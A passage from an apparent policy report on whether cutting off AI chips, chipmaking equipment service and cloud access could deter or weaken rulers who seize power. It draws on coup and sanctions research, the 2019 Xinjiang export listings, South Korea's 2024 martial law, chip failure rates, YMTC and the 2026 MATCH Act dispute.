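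Microsoft cut off services to part of a foreign military without a government ordering it to, which counts against the strongest form of the view that only governments can withhold technology. But the company kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, and the unit reportedly began moving its data elsewhere before the services ended. Microsoft also had more precise control than most chipmakers have. A cloud company knows who its customers are and can switch off one account without affecting the others. Once a chip has changed hands a few times, its maker usually cannot tell who has it or switch it off.

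### From jet engines to chips

Fulton knew from the card whose engine he had, and he had a good idea what it had been used for. Few people who make AI hardware know that much about who uses it and for what. The main exceptions are staff who support finished accelerators and engineers who service chip factories in the ruler's country, although those factories may also supply hospitals and businesses.

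The East Kilbride workers also had the engines in their own building, so Chile was eight engines short as soon as they refused to do the repairs. If an ASML engineer refuses a service visit, the customer still has the machine, and it keeps running until something goes wrong. In chipmaking, the closest equivalent to those engines would be a part that a customer has sent back to the manufacturer for repair.

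Chip workers, like the Scottish workers, would divide according to how much they stood to lose by refusing. Engineers who stopped serving one of ASML's biggest customers would have as much to lose as the submarine builders at Greenock. A team that supports a few government data centers in a small country could refuse with little harm to itself or the company, as at East Kilbride. Refusal is therefore most likely where a customer depends heavily on a supplier that can easily do without its business. This is much truer of a minor autocracy that imports its accelerators than of the United States or China.

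Workers also need a reason to care about people they have never met. Workers at East Kilbride could sympathize with the junta's victims because many were fellow trade unionists, the kind of link that Galtung's chain requires. Chip engineers might feel similar sympathy if a ruler imprisoned scientists or fellow engineers. A disputed election would be less likely to move them, particularly if colleagues from that country disagreed about who had won.

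Managers at East Kilbride also found it hard to punish anyone because the stewards and the works committee backed Fulton. Hunter at Polaroid and the protesters at Microsoft lacked that protection. Collective agreements cover most of ASML's employees, but a union that negotiates their pay might not defend them over a political boycott. The Scottish engineers' national union leaders abandoned them within six months.

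British law has since become less favorable to such boycotts. The Herald says current employment law would make one impossible, and Tribune describes how legislation from the Thatcher years onward has made unions reluctant to take political action. Engineers can still resign or ask for other work. A few resignations might be enough to stop the work if the skill is rare, but otherwise the company will send someone else. A government can also use the law to force a withdrawal, as Washington did with American chip engineers in China in 2022.

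## Whether foreign governments act against power grabs

The US government withdrew American engineers from Chinese chip factories in 2022 because it feared China's military strength, not in response to a power grab. If governments hold most of the leverage over AI hardware, people resisting a power grab need to know how foreign governments usually respond to one. Political scientists have studied this mainly through coups in poorer countries, where outsiders had leverage because they gave aid.

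### Aid and elections after coups

In 1999 the head of Niger's presidential guard, Daouda Malam Wanké, overthrew the president and assured the European Union that elections would follow soon. Aid paid for about 80 percent of the government's operating budget, so he badly needed European goodwill. In *Electoral Reversals* (2011), an early draft of their 2014 article, Goemans and Marinov tested whether such dependence generally leads to elections.

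Between 1960 and 1990, 25 percent of 167 successful coups were followed by a competitive election within five years. From 1991 to 2004, 74 percent of 43 were. An election counted as competitive if opposition parties could run and the leader's own office was at stake. The coups were identified from records of how leaders in 164 countries entered and left office.

Goemans and Marinov gave Western governments much of the credit. During the Cold War these governments often judged a coup by which side the plotters were on, but afterwards the United States and the European Union began to tie aid to elections. Outsiders can rarely act fast enough to stop a coup, but donors can set conditions afterwards, while the new ruler is consolidating his power and needs money.

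Their model shows how this could also deter coups. A plotter seizes power with probability α. He can then hold elections, whose outcome is worth m to him, or try to rule without them, which succeeds with probability β and is worth 1 if it does. If leaving the existing government alone is worth s, he will attempt a coup only when

α × max(β, m) ≥ s

Suppose a coup plotter has a 0.6 chance of seizing power (α). Once in power, staying is worth 0.7 to him (β) and holding elections is worth 0.5 (m), while not attempting a coup is worth 0.35 (s). The coup is worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is more than 0.35, so he attempts it and stays in power if it succeeds. If donors' threats cut β to 0.4, he would do better to hold elections after seizing power. The coup is then worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so he doesn't attempt it, although his chance of seizing power is still 0.6. A threat to withhold chips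 could deter him in the same way, even if the shortage would come far too late to stop the coup itself.

Goemans and Marinov followed each country year by year after its coup and estimated the chance of a competitive election. They compared countries by aid as a share of GDP, controlling for income, growth, time since the coup and several features of the country and the plotters.

| | 1960–1990 | 1991–2001 |
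|---|---|---|
| Effect of aid dependence (change in log odds) | −0.25 | 2.71 |
| Standard error | 1.70 | 0.84 |
| Country-years | 984 | 301 |
| Countries | 61 | 46 |

Aid had no detectable effect on the odds of an election during the Cold War. In the 1990s, extra aid worth 10 percent of GDP multiplied the odds of an election in a given year by about 1.3. Former French colonies also became much more likely to hold elections, which may reflect pressure from France, possibly including the threat of force.

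Goemans and Marinov described the result more strikingly, as a rise in the yearly chance of an election from 12 percent in countries with very low dependence on aid to 30 percent in countries with very high dependence. They set those levels two standard deviations below and above the average. Across both periods, aid averaged 9 percent of GDP with a standard deviation of 13 points, so the lower level is probably below zero, and the difference between real countries would be smaller.

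Donors did carry out some of their threats. After 1991, Western aid fell by an average of 20 percent in the year of a coup, whereas before then it had not changed on average. Coup leaders cut off by the West also had fewer alternatives because, as Goemans notes in *A coup for democracy*, the Soviet collapse had removed a major source of aid to poor countries. The study ends in 2001, partly to avoid the effects of China's growing presence in developing countries, so its results may overstate the effect of Western pressure on a ruler who can turn to Beijing.

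Elections may also change less than donors hope. The coup leader was out of power after the vote in about three-quarters of cases, and observers judged 82 percent of the monitored elections since the Cold War free of fraud. But countries gained an average of less than one point on a 21-point democracy scale in the five years after a coup, according to the political scientist Oisín Tansey (Oxford University Press, 2016). Foreign pressure seems better at getting a coup leader to hold a vote than at changing how the country is governed afterwards.

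### What condemnation does to coup leaders

Aid dependence measures how exposed a ruler is to pressure, not whether anyone applies it. In *Even Generals Need Friends*, Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018) used events data, which record who did what to whom, to compare how people at home and abroad responded to coups with how long the new leaders lasted. They expected hostile reactions to shorten a leader's rule, and found that international responses greatly affected its length, especially when they came from powerful actors. They also found tentative evidence that other states mattered most during the Cold War and international organizations afterwards.

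A leader who falls sooner may still rule more harshly in the meantime. Thyne and Hitch (2020), in *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*, argued that coup leaders supported by democracies have a reason to hold elections, because they want to keep that support. A leader condemned abroad has less to gain from elections and may become more repressive to survive. The paper's tests of how states and international organizations responded to coups supported the broader claim that outsiders help determine how democratic the new government becomes.

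This seems to conflict with the finding that dependence on Western aid led to elections. The most likely explanation is that donors offered rulers a way to regain aid. Goemans and Marinov found that countries that held elections were much better placed to recover their aid than those that did not. Condemnation without such an offer gives a ruler no reward for holding elections. If suppliers of AI hardware cut off a ruler, they would probably do better to name the conditions for resuming supply than to declare a permanent ban.

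Both studies of foreign reactions face the same difficulty because governments do not condemn coups at random. They are more likely to condemn a leader who has shot protesters or jailed the opposition. Such a leader would probably have become a dictator anyway, so condemnation would look more harmful to democracy than it is. Governments may also hold back when they expect a leader to last, because they will have to deal with him. This would make condemnation look more effective at shortening a leader's rule than it is.

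A foreign government's response to a power grab can be mixed, as the American response to Egypt's 2013 coup was. After the army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, most Western states condemned the coup. Some American senators wanted to halt aid, while leading members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee wanted to keep it to retain influence. American law restricts aid after a coup until civilians return to office, so President Obama avoided calling the overthrow a coup. The United States withheld some weapons for a time but continued aid, and, as Thyne and Hitch put it, "democracy derailed".

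Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait also supported Egypt's generals, pledging $12 billion within days of the coup, several times what the United States gave in a year. This fits a finding by Tansey, Koehler and Schmotz that autocracies with closer ties to other autocracies have a lower risk of breakdown. Such ties give people on both sides a stake in keeping the regime in place. A ruler who loses one foreign supplier might therefore get help from governments that fear the example his fall would set.

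### Foreign patrons and their clients

*The Durability of Client Regimes* (Casey, 2020) tested whether foreign support protects rulers, as it should if losing that support endangers them. The paper used data on all autocracies that had a great-power sponsor between 1946 and 2010. Sponsorship by the United States, France or Britain was not associated with longer survival, while Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk of collapse.

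Casey's explanation is that the Soviet Union imposed effective methods of preventing coups on its clients, while the Western powers did not, so Western clients stayed vulnerable to their generals. A patron's money and weapons are of limited use to a ruler whose officers can turn the weapons on him.

Withdrawing Western support could still matter. Patrons may give most to the clients in most danger, which would hide any benefit of their support. A ruler who has organized his army and budget around a patron is also worse off after a sudden withdrawal than one who never had a patron. Casey's result does, however, weaken the assumption, common among critics of Western foreign policy, that a dictator would fall if his sponsors stopped supporting him.

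AI hardware could resemble Soviet help more than Western help. If automated surveillance identified disloyal officers, or automated weapons replaced some of their soldiers, foreign chips would protect a ruler against coups. Losing the supplier could then make him vulnerable to a coup again. This is only an inference from Casey's explanation, since the patrons he studied did not sell such systems, but it suggests that the type of foreign help matters more than its monetary value.

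### Pressure from the neighbors

In 2001 the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) adopted a rule of zero tolerance for power obtained or kept by unconstitutional means. According to Africa Policy Research Institute's *Military Power Grab in West Africa*, five coups took place in the region between then and August 2020, and democracy eventually returned after each one. Regional pressure forced that return in Mali in 2012, but elsewhere it came about through a popular uprising, a rival officer or the plotters' own choice.

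Soldiers have seized power in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso and Niger, and neighboring governments have responded more harshly to some coups than to others. After Mali's coups, they suspended financial transactions, closed borders and froze assets. In Guinea and Burkina Faso, ECOWAS and the African Union only suspended the countries' membership, froze assets and banned travel, according to DIIS's *The “politics of coups” shape the response to West Africa´s military juntas*. Both organizations had clear written policies against unconstitutional takeovers, but those policies did not determine how severely they punished each one.

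After Niger's coup in July 2023, foreign governments imposed something close to the cut-off this report considers. Nigeria, which supplied about 70 percent of Niger's electricity, cut off the power. ECOWAS also closed borders, blocked financial transactions and threatened to invade. Niger was poor, landlocked and heavily dependent on the neighbors punishing it.

The leaders of Niger's 2023 coup stayed in power. Chatham House's *Niger coup underlines challenge to democracy across West Africa* (2023) noted that only the military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Guinea, and the head of Russia's Wagner mercenary group, had supported them. It also warned that isolation might make them less willing to back down. ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions in February 2024, while the elected president was still in detention. Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso left the bloc in January 2025, and in March the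 coup leader, General Abdourahamane Tiani, began a five-year term as president.

When Nigeria cut off electricity to Niger, nearly everyone in the towns was affected, including families and clinics, but the army could run generators. Niger depended heavily on this foreign supply, yet its new rulers did not give in. The generals had soldiers to protect them and probably expected losing office to be worse for them than the blackouts.

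### When the leader is already in office

These coups all brought in new rulers. In a self-coup, a lawful leader uses unlawful means to stay in power or take more of it, for instance by sending troops to close parliament. The researchers John Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times, counted 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945, including failed attempts. Two were in countries central to the AI supply chain. One was President Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 election result by pressuring local officials and the vice president. The other was South Korea's declaration of martial law in December 2024, which the German research institute GIGA (2025) also calls a self-coup.

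Foreign governments have weaker rules for power grabs by sitting leaders than for coups that remove them. The American aid law applies when someone deposes a "duly elected head of government", which a president who shuts down the legislature has not done. His ambassadors also stay in place, he still has a seat at summits, and existing contracts still carry his signature. A foreign government that wants to avoid a quarrel can usually find a legal argument for doing nothing.

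Some leaders stay in power without a self-coup. Chin and Wright don't count it as a self-coup when a legislature and courts approve longer terms by constitutional means, however bad that may be for democracy. China's legislature did this in 2018 when it abolished the limit on presidential terms. The White House said that was a decision for China.

Researchers have done little systematic work on how foreigners respond to self-coups, but two Latin American cases a year apart show what foreign pressure can do. In the first, in April 1992, Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, closed Congress with the army's backing. The United States suspended most aid, and the Organization of American States pressed for a return to democracy. Fujimori promised an election for a new assembly, which his supporters won that November. Relations improved, and he stayed in office until 2000.

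In May 1993 President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala suspended the constitution and tried to dissolve Congress. The United States suspended aid and threatened to end trade preferences that Guatemalan exporters relied on. Business leaders turned against Serrano, the Constitutional Court ruled his actions illegal, and the army forced him out within a week. Foreign pressure helped because it gave powerful Guatemalans a reason to abandon a president who was already weak. Alberto Fujimori, by contrast, was popular and kept the army on his side when he dissolved Peru's Congress in 1992.

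Sometimes foreign governments respond even more mildly. After President Kais Saied of Tunisia suspended parliament in 2021 and then ruled by decree, European governments expressed concern, but in 2023 the European Union signed an agreement with him that included €105 million to help reduce migration. Tansey warned in 2016 that democracies regularly overlook power grabs when an ally or a strategically important country is involved.

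In the dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, Zhu found that leaders who unlawfully extended their own rule also stayed in office longer than leaders installed by coups. A weaker foreign response could be part of the reason. But a sitting president starts with a party, loyal officials and often some real popularity, which a colonel has to build after a coup. The comparison does not show how much each of these advantages contributes.

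### Applying the evidence to AI powers

In the Goemans and Marinov data, countries in the aftermath of a coup had an average income of $1,404 per person, compared with $5,235 for all countries (in 1995 dollars). They were mostly poor states dealing with much richer donors. The governments that might rely most on advanced AI include the United States and China, which receive almost no aid relative to the size of their economies. The aid results are therefore weak evidence about either of them, or about any other large economy that doesn't need aid.

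Chips could still give outsiders leverage that aid does not. A rich government can replace lost aid with its own money, but it can't quickly buy a replacement for the only company that makes EUV machines. Nobody has tested whether the pattern found with aid would hold for such a product. The foreign governments that control it would also risk retaliation, which donors to Niger or Guatemala seldom had to worry about.

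The wider record of sanctions is only modestly encouraging. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, the economist Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged sanctions at least partly successful in 34 percent of 204 episodes, and in 31 percent of those that aimed at regime change or democratization. The political scientist Robert Pape rechecked the 40 successes counted in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He thought many of the others were cases where military force explained the outcome or the target had never conceded.

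These counts may understate the effect of threatening sanctions. If a would-be ruler gives up his plan because he expects sanctions, none are imposed and the episode may never enter the data. Threats are most likely to deter when they are credible, and Western governments' uneven responses to power grabs in Egypt, Peru and Tunisia have given would-be rulers good reason to doubt such threats.

### The Xinjiang listings of 2019

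Technology controls have mostly served military aims, but the United States has used them at least once in response to a government's treatment of its own people. From about 2017, the authorities in Xinjiang, a region in western China, detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim minorities. The police used cameras, face recognition, checkpoints and phone data to decide whom to stop and investigate.

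On October 7, 2019, BIS, the American export-control agency, added 28 Chinese organizations to its Entity List, citing human rights abuses against Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Suppliers now needed a license to send these organizations anything covered by American export rules, and for most items officials would presume against granting one. Twenty of the organizations were public security bodies in Xinjiang. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the face-recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and the speech-recognition company iFlytek.

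These rules left large gaps. They did not cover many foreign-made products with little American content, and they did not stop Americans from working for the listed companies. Equipment already installed in Xinjiang's streets and police stations did not need a new license. In October 2022 the US government extended its controls to more foreign-made chips for several of the same companies, but as part of a package aimed at China's military and supercomputers.

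The companies suffered less than one might have expected. Hikvision had stockpiled components, and its revenue grew from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to 81 billion in 2021. SenseTime raised about $740 million when it listed in Hong Kong in December 2021. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that SenseTime had obtained restricted technology through subsidiaries and that iFlytek had rented access to advanced American chips. Megvii never completed its planned Hong Kong listing, though the American restrictions were only one of its problems. Sales figures don't show how much better these companies' products would have been with unrestricted access to American parts.

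Whether the listings reduced repression is even harder to establish. In December 2019 Xinjiang's governor announced that everyone in the camps, which the government called training centers, had "graduated". The announcement may have been a response to outside pressure, but it also came only weeks after journalists published leaked documents about the camps, and the authorities had moved many detainees into prisons. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in the region might amount to crimes against humanity.

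Some evidence suggests that the restrictions affected business in Xinjiang itself. In March 2023 BIS listed five Hikvision subsidiaries there, and the company had reportedly ended their local contracts by late 2024. That may have made it harder for the police to maintain or expand the systems, but they could turn to other Chinese suppliers. The case is weak evidence of what cutting off the most advanced chips could do, because the United States had no monopoly on cameras or the skills needed to run them.

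The BIS listings are more informative about a government's motives. The United States was willing to accept some lost sales over abuses in a country it already regarded as a rival. BIS announced the listings three days before a round of trade talks with China, though officials said the two were unrelated. In June 2020 President Trump told an interviewer that he had held off imposing sanctions on Chinese officials over the camps because he was in the middle of a trade deal. He approved such sanctions that July, about six months after signing the deal.

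## How soon a cut-off would weaken a ruler

Governments or workers willing to punish a power grab still have to do it in time. Some power grabs succeed or fail in a single night. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on December 3, 2024, and had to lift it about six hours later.

### Six hours in Seoul

Yoon accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of "anti-state activities". His declaration suspended political activity, including the assembly's sessions, and restricted the press. The army deployed about 1,580 soldiers. But under South Korean law a simple majority of the assembly can end martial law, so much depended on whether enough legislators could get into the chamber and vote.

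| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| 22:28 | The defense minister tells a commander to arrest a list of politicians |
| 00:36 | Soldiers break windows and enter the assembly building |
| 00:48 | Legislators open an emergency session |
| 00:50 | Yoon and the defense minister order commanders to break into the chamber and drag legislators out |
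| 01:02 | All 190 legislators present vote to end martial law |
| 01:11 | Soldiers begin to withdraw |
| 04:30 | The cabinet formally ends martial law |

The legislators who voted came from both Yoon's own party and the opposition, and protesters gathered to support them. Officials and soldiers helped by doing less than Yoon wanted. The deputy director of the intelligence service refused to help with the arrests, and the national police chief later testified that he had ignored a request to track the politicians down. Some of the troops sent to seize the election commission's computers drove slowly, pulled into rest stops or ate noodles at a convenience store. The assembly impeached Yoon on December 14, the Constitutional Court removed him the following April, and in February 2026 a court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection.

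All of these people were Koreans whose cooperation Yoon depended on. South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory and imports the machines for making it, but neither fact made any difference that night. Even if an engineer in Veldhoven had resigned as soon as the news broke, it would have changed nothing before 04:30.

Yoon had much more time to prepare for martial law than anyone else had to respond to it. According to prosecutors, he met his future defense minister and others about ten times from March 2024 to discuss martial law. Opposition politicians warned of it in September, but the president's office called the claim groundless. A leader with nine months to plan can stock up on chips and spare parts, and foreign suppliers could hardly cut off an elected government during that time because of a rumor.

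Automation would have made the night more dangerous, because armed drones, unlike soldiers, would not have stopped to eat. But the army would already have owned the drones' chips, which would have kept working whatever foreign engineers did.

A supply cut-off therefore might work only against power grabs that take longer, or against a ruler who has seized power but still has to secure it. Niger's generals were still securing theirs when neighboring countries lifted most sanctions after seven months. Whether a cut-off of AI hardware could weaken a ruler in that time depends on how long his existing chips last.

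### What keeps running

AI chips in a government data center can start without the manufacturer's permission. After a cut-off, the ruler gets no new chips, replacement boards, software updates or visits from the manufacturer's technicians, but the installed chips keep working until parts break that the ruler's own staff cannot fix.

Large clusters fail often. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a cluster of 3,000 AI chips that ran for 56.6 hours between failures at best. At that rate, it would have about 155 failures a year, or one for every 19 chips. The failures counted here are interruptions, which operators can often end by restarting the machine or replacing a cable.

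Figures for permanent chip losses are harder to find. The closest public evidence comes from Meta's 2024 description of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. In 54 days, faulty chips and faulty chip memory interrupted training 220 times. If every one of those faults had permanently disabled a chip, Meta would have been losing about 9 percent of its chips a year. Some of the chips were probably repairable, and Meta was running them hard, so a government that ran its chips more gently might lose fewer.

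IBM's experience was worse. Its hardware failed at a rate of 2 to 5 percent a month, and many of the failures needed vendor repair, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from such faults. A cut-off would end vendor repair. If nobody repaired anything, a loss of 2 percent a month would leave 78 percent of the hardware after a year, and 5 percent a month would leave 54 percent. Assuming no repairs is extreme, because technicians can take working parts from one broken server to mend another.

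Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, analyzed two and a half years of errors on Delta, an American research supercomputer that uses three kinds of Nvidia chip. The chips' memory was more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of their hardware, and the weakest component was a small processor that helps to manage the chip. Cui estimated that operators of larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent more capacity than their work requires to cover failures. Operators keep this margin for temporary outages, but after a cut-off a ruler could also use it for a while to make up for chips that fail permanently. If he had 20 percent to spare and lost 9 percent of his chips a year, he would have enough for about two years.

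Newer chips may not last as long as older ones. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* also cites a finding that H100s go less than a third as long between memory errors as A100s, the previous generation. But judging by Cui's evidence, memory is a small part of the problem.

Companies also retire chips that still work, because newer ones do more calculation for the same electricity. In 2025 Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of change in AI. A ruler who cannot buy newer chips has no reason to throw out the old ones, so these accounting assumptions are weak evidence of how long he could keep going without new chips.

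### Wearing out and falling behind

A simple illustration separates two kinds of damage. Suppose a ruler loses 9 percent of his chips each year at a constant rate and can replace none of them. The share left after t years is

exp(−0.09t)

Suppose also that a rival state starts with the same number of chips and doubles its stock every year. The ruler's chips as a share of the rival's are then

exp(−0.09t) / 2ᵗ

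| Years since the cut-off | Ruler's chips | Rival's chips | Ruler's chips as a share of the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 91 | 200 | 46% |
| 2 | 84 | 400 | 21% |
| 3 | 76 | 800 | 10% |
| 5 | 64 | 3,200 | 2% |

A year after the cut-off, the ruler still has 91 percent of his chips, so the systems he uses to monitor citizens and pay police would hardly be affected. But he has less than half as many chips as the rival, and after five years he has 2 percent as many. Nearly all of that gap comes from the rival's growth. Even if none of the ruler's chips broke, he would have only 3 percent as many as the rival after five years.

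Both rates are assumptions. Doubling every year for five years is fast but plausible. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had more than doubled each year since 2019, partly because newer chips were more powerful. The loss rate is less certain, and real hardware does not fail at a constant rate. It tends to fail more often when it is new and again when it is old.

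A higher loss rate would leave the ruler with far fewer chips in later years but would change little in the first few weeks. If he lost 5 percent a month, he would have about 5 percent of his chips after five years instead of 64 percent. He would still have 95 percent after one month, and some power grabs take less time than that.

The ruler also chooses which work to give up. If policing, surveillance and tax collection needed a fifth of his chips, he could keep all three running in full until the other four-fifths had failed. That would take more than six years if 2 percent of the remaining chips failed each month, and about two and a half years at 5 percent. His ability to police the population would therefore be among the last things to weaken, though he would have to take chips from hospitals, universities and businesses, and the people who lost them might turn against him.

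Better software could stretch this period further, because programmers keep finding ways to get the same results from fewer calculations. But the ruler's opponents might get better AI from abroad and use it, for instance, to find holes in his security systems. His old chips would then be less useful to him even if they all still worked. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

A cut-off does most harm to a ruler who is competing with other states in weapons, intelligence or industry. A general who runs a small country and mainly wants his police cameras to work can fall behind in AI for years without minding much. This is a problem for the idea of worker refusal, because engineers lose least by refusing small customers like him.

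### YMTC after the engineers left

A ruler with his own chip factories could replace broken chips, so his suppliers would have to stop the factories too. The closest thing to a test of this is the case of YMTC, the Chinese memory-chip maker that lost its American service engineers in October 2022.

In the final weeks before the rule took effect, YMTC tried to buy all the equipment and spare parts it could, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*. It also needed people to install and repair the machines, and outsiders did not know whether its own engineers could. The trade paper DigiTimes thought YMTC's output was secure for the time being, but Tom's Hardware expected that without help the company would eventually have to cut or even stop production.

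The US government put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022, which further restricted what it could buy, and the company reportedly planned to lay off up to a tenth of its staff. In November 2023 the Financial Times reported that YMTC had raised billions of dollars more to adapt to the restrictions.

But YMTC did not stop. In early 2025 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found YMTC memory with about 270 layers in a drive sold to the public, more than twice the 128-layer threshold in the October 2022 rule. Market researchers estimated that year that YMTC made roughly a tenth of the world's flash memory. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, written while Congress was debating the MATCH Act, still describes YMTC as one of China's two dominant memory makers, important enough that trouble at its factories would raise prices worldwide.

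This is good evidence that a factory can survive the loss of many foreign specialists, at least if it has spare parts in stock and a government willing to pay. It is weaker evidence about a complete cut-off. YMTC could still get help from ASML staff who were not US persons, and CSIS says YMTC relies heavily on ASML's equipment. Flash memory is also easier to keep making under restrictions than AI processors are, because its makers add capacity by stacking more layers and do not need the finest lithography.

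### Whether a service ban would stop Chinese factories

The MATCH Act set off a dispute in 2026 about what happens to a lithography machine when its maker stops servicing it. The act's first version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China.

China has a large fleet of immersion DUV machines to keep running. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reported that about 270 of the 343 machines came from ASML and could make 7-nanometer processors. Immersion machines, the best kind of DUV machine, sharpen the image by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer.

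People who favor a ban emphasize how much maintenance these machines need. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) says they need specialized service about every six months and that ASML often does the work on site. If those services are spread evenly over the year, half the machines would be overdue three months after a ban, and all of them after six. According to the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce, *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cited sources who expected China's machines to deteriorate sharply within a year without routine ASML maintenance.

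ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff inside the chip factories to calibrate machines and swap parts. Some experts it cites think the machines would be inoperable within a year of a cut-off. ChinaTalk disagrees, because most of the field engineers in China are Chinese and would stay when their employers left. It concludes that factories there "will not screech to a halt".

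Parts are a bigger worry than labor. A DUV machine's laser wears out, and an ASML engineer normally replaces it with one from an authorized maker, such as ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Gigaphoton of Japan. ChinaTalk found the bill unclear on whether those companies could keep supplying lasers, and said that nobody really knows what would happen to the supply. A Chinese factory that could not get lasers from anyone would have to shut machines down, no matter how good its engineers were.

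A machine that still runs may no longer be precise enough to make AI chips. A modern 7-nanometer processor needs more than 80 lithography steps, by the American Enterprise Institute's count, and with DUV a factory has to expose the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times each. Every exposure must line up with the ones before it. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* explains that vibration and heat disrupt this alignment as patterns get denser, and that factories can recover some of the precision lost to wear by fitting better wafer stages, the moving tables that hold the wafer. An aging machine that can't line up four exposures might still be able to make the simpler chips in cars and appliances, which need only one exposure per layer.

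Advanced chips would therefore probably be affected first, and their yields are already low. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that as few as 20 percent of the chips from the 5-nanometer process at SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, are usable. It still expected the existing machines to print the 1.6 million processor chips that Huawei wanted for 2026. A factory could protect that output by moving its best machines to AI chips and delaying cheaper products.

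Other critics quoted by IO+ doubt that a freeze on maintenance would stop China's progress at all, since its chipmakers could take apart and copy the scanners they own. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October 2026 that the bill would speed up Chinese competitors, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. ASML would lose substantial revenue under a ban, so Dassen had an obvious reason to argue against it. Supporters had a reason to promise quick results, and the six-month and one-year figures both come from the same CNAS report.

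The most likely outcome is between the two, with a gradual loss of output that starts within months and is greatest for the most advanced chips. YMTC's experience counts against the forecasts of collapse within a year, though YMTC never lost ASML's support altogether. Nobody will know much more until a government bars ASML from servicing a large fleet of machines, which the softened bill would not do outright.

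Even the fastest of these forecasts is slow compared with a struggle for power at home. A halt to service would take months to reduce a factory's output. Wafers already on the line could keep finished chips coming for up to six months more, and only then would the stock of chips in the ruler's data centers start to shrink, by about 9 percent a year. If the cut-off began on the day a president cancelled an election, his army would probably have settled whether he stayed in power long before he ran short of chips.

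### Switching hardware off from a distance

A supplier that could disable equipment remotely would not have to wait for it to wear out. Companies and governments have confirmed much less about remote disabling than people often suppose.

Nvidia denies that it can disable its chips remotely. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. A week later Nvidia's chief security officer wrote that its chips have no kill switches or back doors and should not have any, because hackers could use them too. That December the company said it was developing software to let data-center owners monitor their chips. The software would be optional, so a ruler who distrusted it could choose not to install it.

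There is less public evidence about ASML. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded, but it relied on unnamed sources, and both companies declined to comment. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, made a more modest claim publicly in 2022, when he told CNN that an invader would find the company's factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts, software and diagnosis. This is the same slow process, in which a factory loses foreign support and eventually stops, though Liu evidently thought a leading-edge factory would stop much sooner than YMTC's critics expected YMTC to.

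Software licenses are a better-established way to cut off a customer. Some programs stop working, or lose features, unless the customer renews a license or gets a new digital key from the supplier. In December 2024 BIS confirmed that its controls cover such keys, including renewals, when they unlock controlled equipment or software. It also restricted software that helps DUV machines make more advanced chips through multiple exposures.

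In 2025 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off China's access to chip-design software. In late May it told the main suppliers, Synopsys and Cadence of the United States and Siemens of Germany, that they needed licenses to supply China. Synopsys stopped its sales and services there within days. The government lifted the restrictions about five weeks later, in early July, as part of a trade truce, and Siemens said it had restored its Chinese customers' access. The restrictions delayed the design of new chips but did not affect chips already in use.

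Some chips that are already running depend on licensed software. Nvidia's virtual GPU software, which lets several users share one chip, slows down over time if it cannot get a license, according to the company's documentation. But customers can keep a license server on their own premises, and a government can avoid needing a license by running its programs directly on the chip with ordinary drivers.

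A foreign company can act fastest by cutting off rented computing. Microsoft disabled services for an Israeli military unit in 2025 without touching any hardware in Israel. A cloud company could do the same to a new ruler on the night he took power, if its executives decided that quickly and their own government let them. A ruler who expects a cut-off can protect himself by switching to machines he owns and keeps in his own country, and he can do this during the months of planning before he takes power.

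## Whether a ruler can replace the foreign workers

A ruler who owns his chips will eventually need new ones, so a patient ruler might try to stop needing foreign suppliers. He could bring the factories to his own country, recruit the foreign workers or copy their skills, or have machines do the work. Governments have been trying the first two for years, and their results give some idea of how quickly a supplier might lose leverage over a ruler.

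### TSMC's factories in Arizona

TSMC chose Phoenix, Arizona, for its first advanced American factory in 2020 and has since raised its planned investment there from $12 billion to $265 billion. The first factory has made chips in volume since late 2024, and its yields match those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. The site made a profit of about $514 million in 2025. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026. In October 2025, Nvidia showed the first wafer of its Blackwell AI chips made there.

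The other factories are further off. The table below combines dates from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). It lists generations of manufacturing technology, such as N4 and A16, from oldest to newest.

| Arizona plant | Process | Stage in late 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First factory | N4 | Running | Since late 2024 |
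| Second factory | N3 | Building finished, machines due from the fourth quarter | Second half of 2027 |
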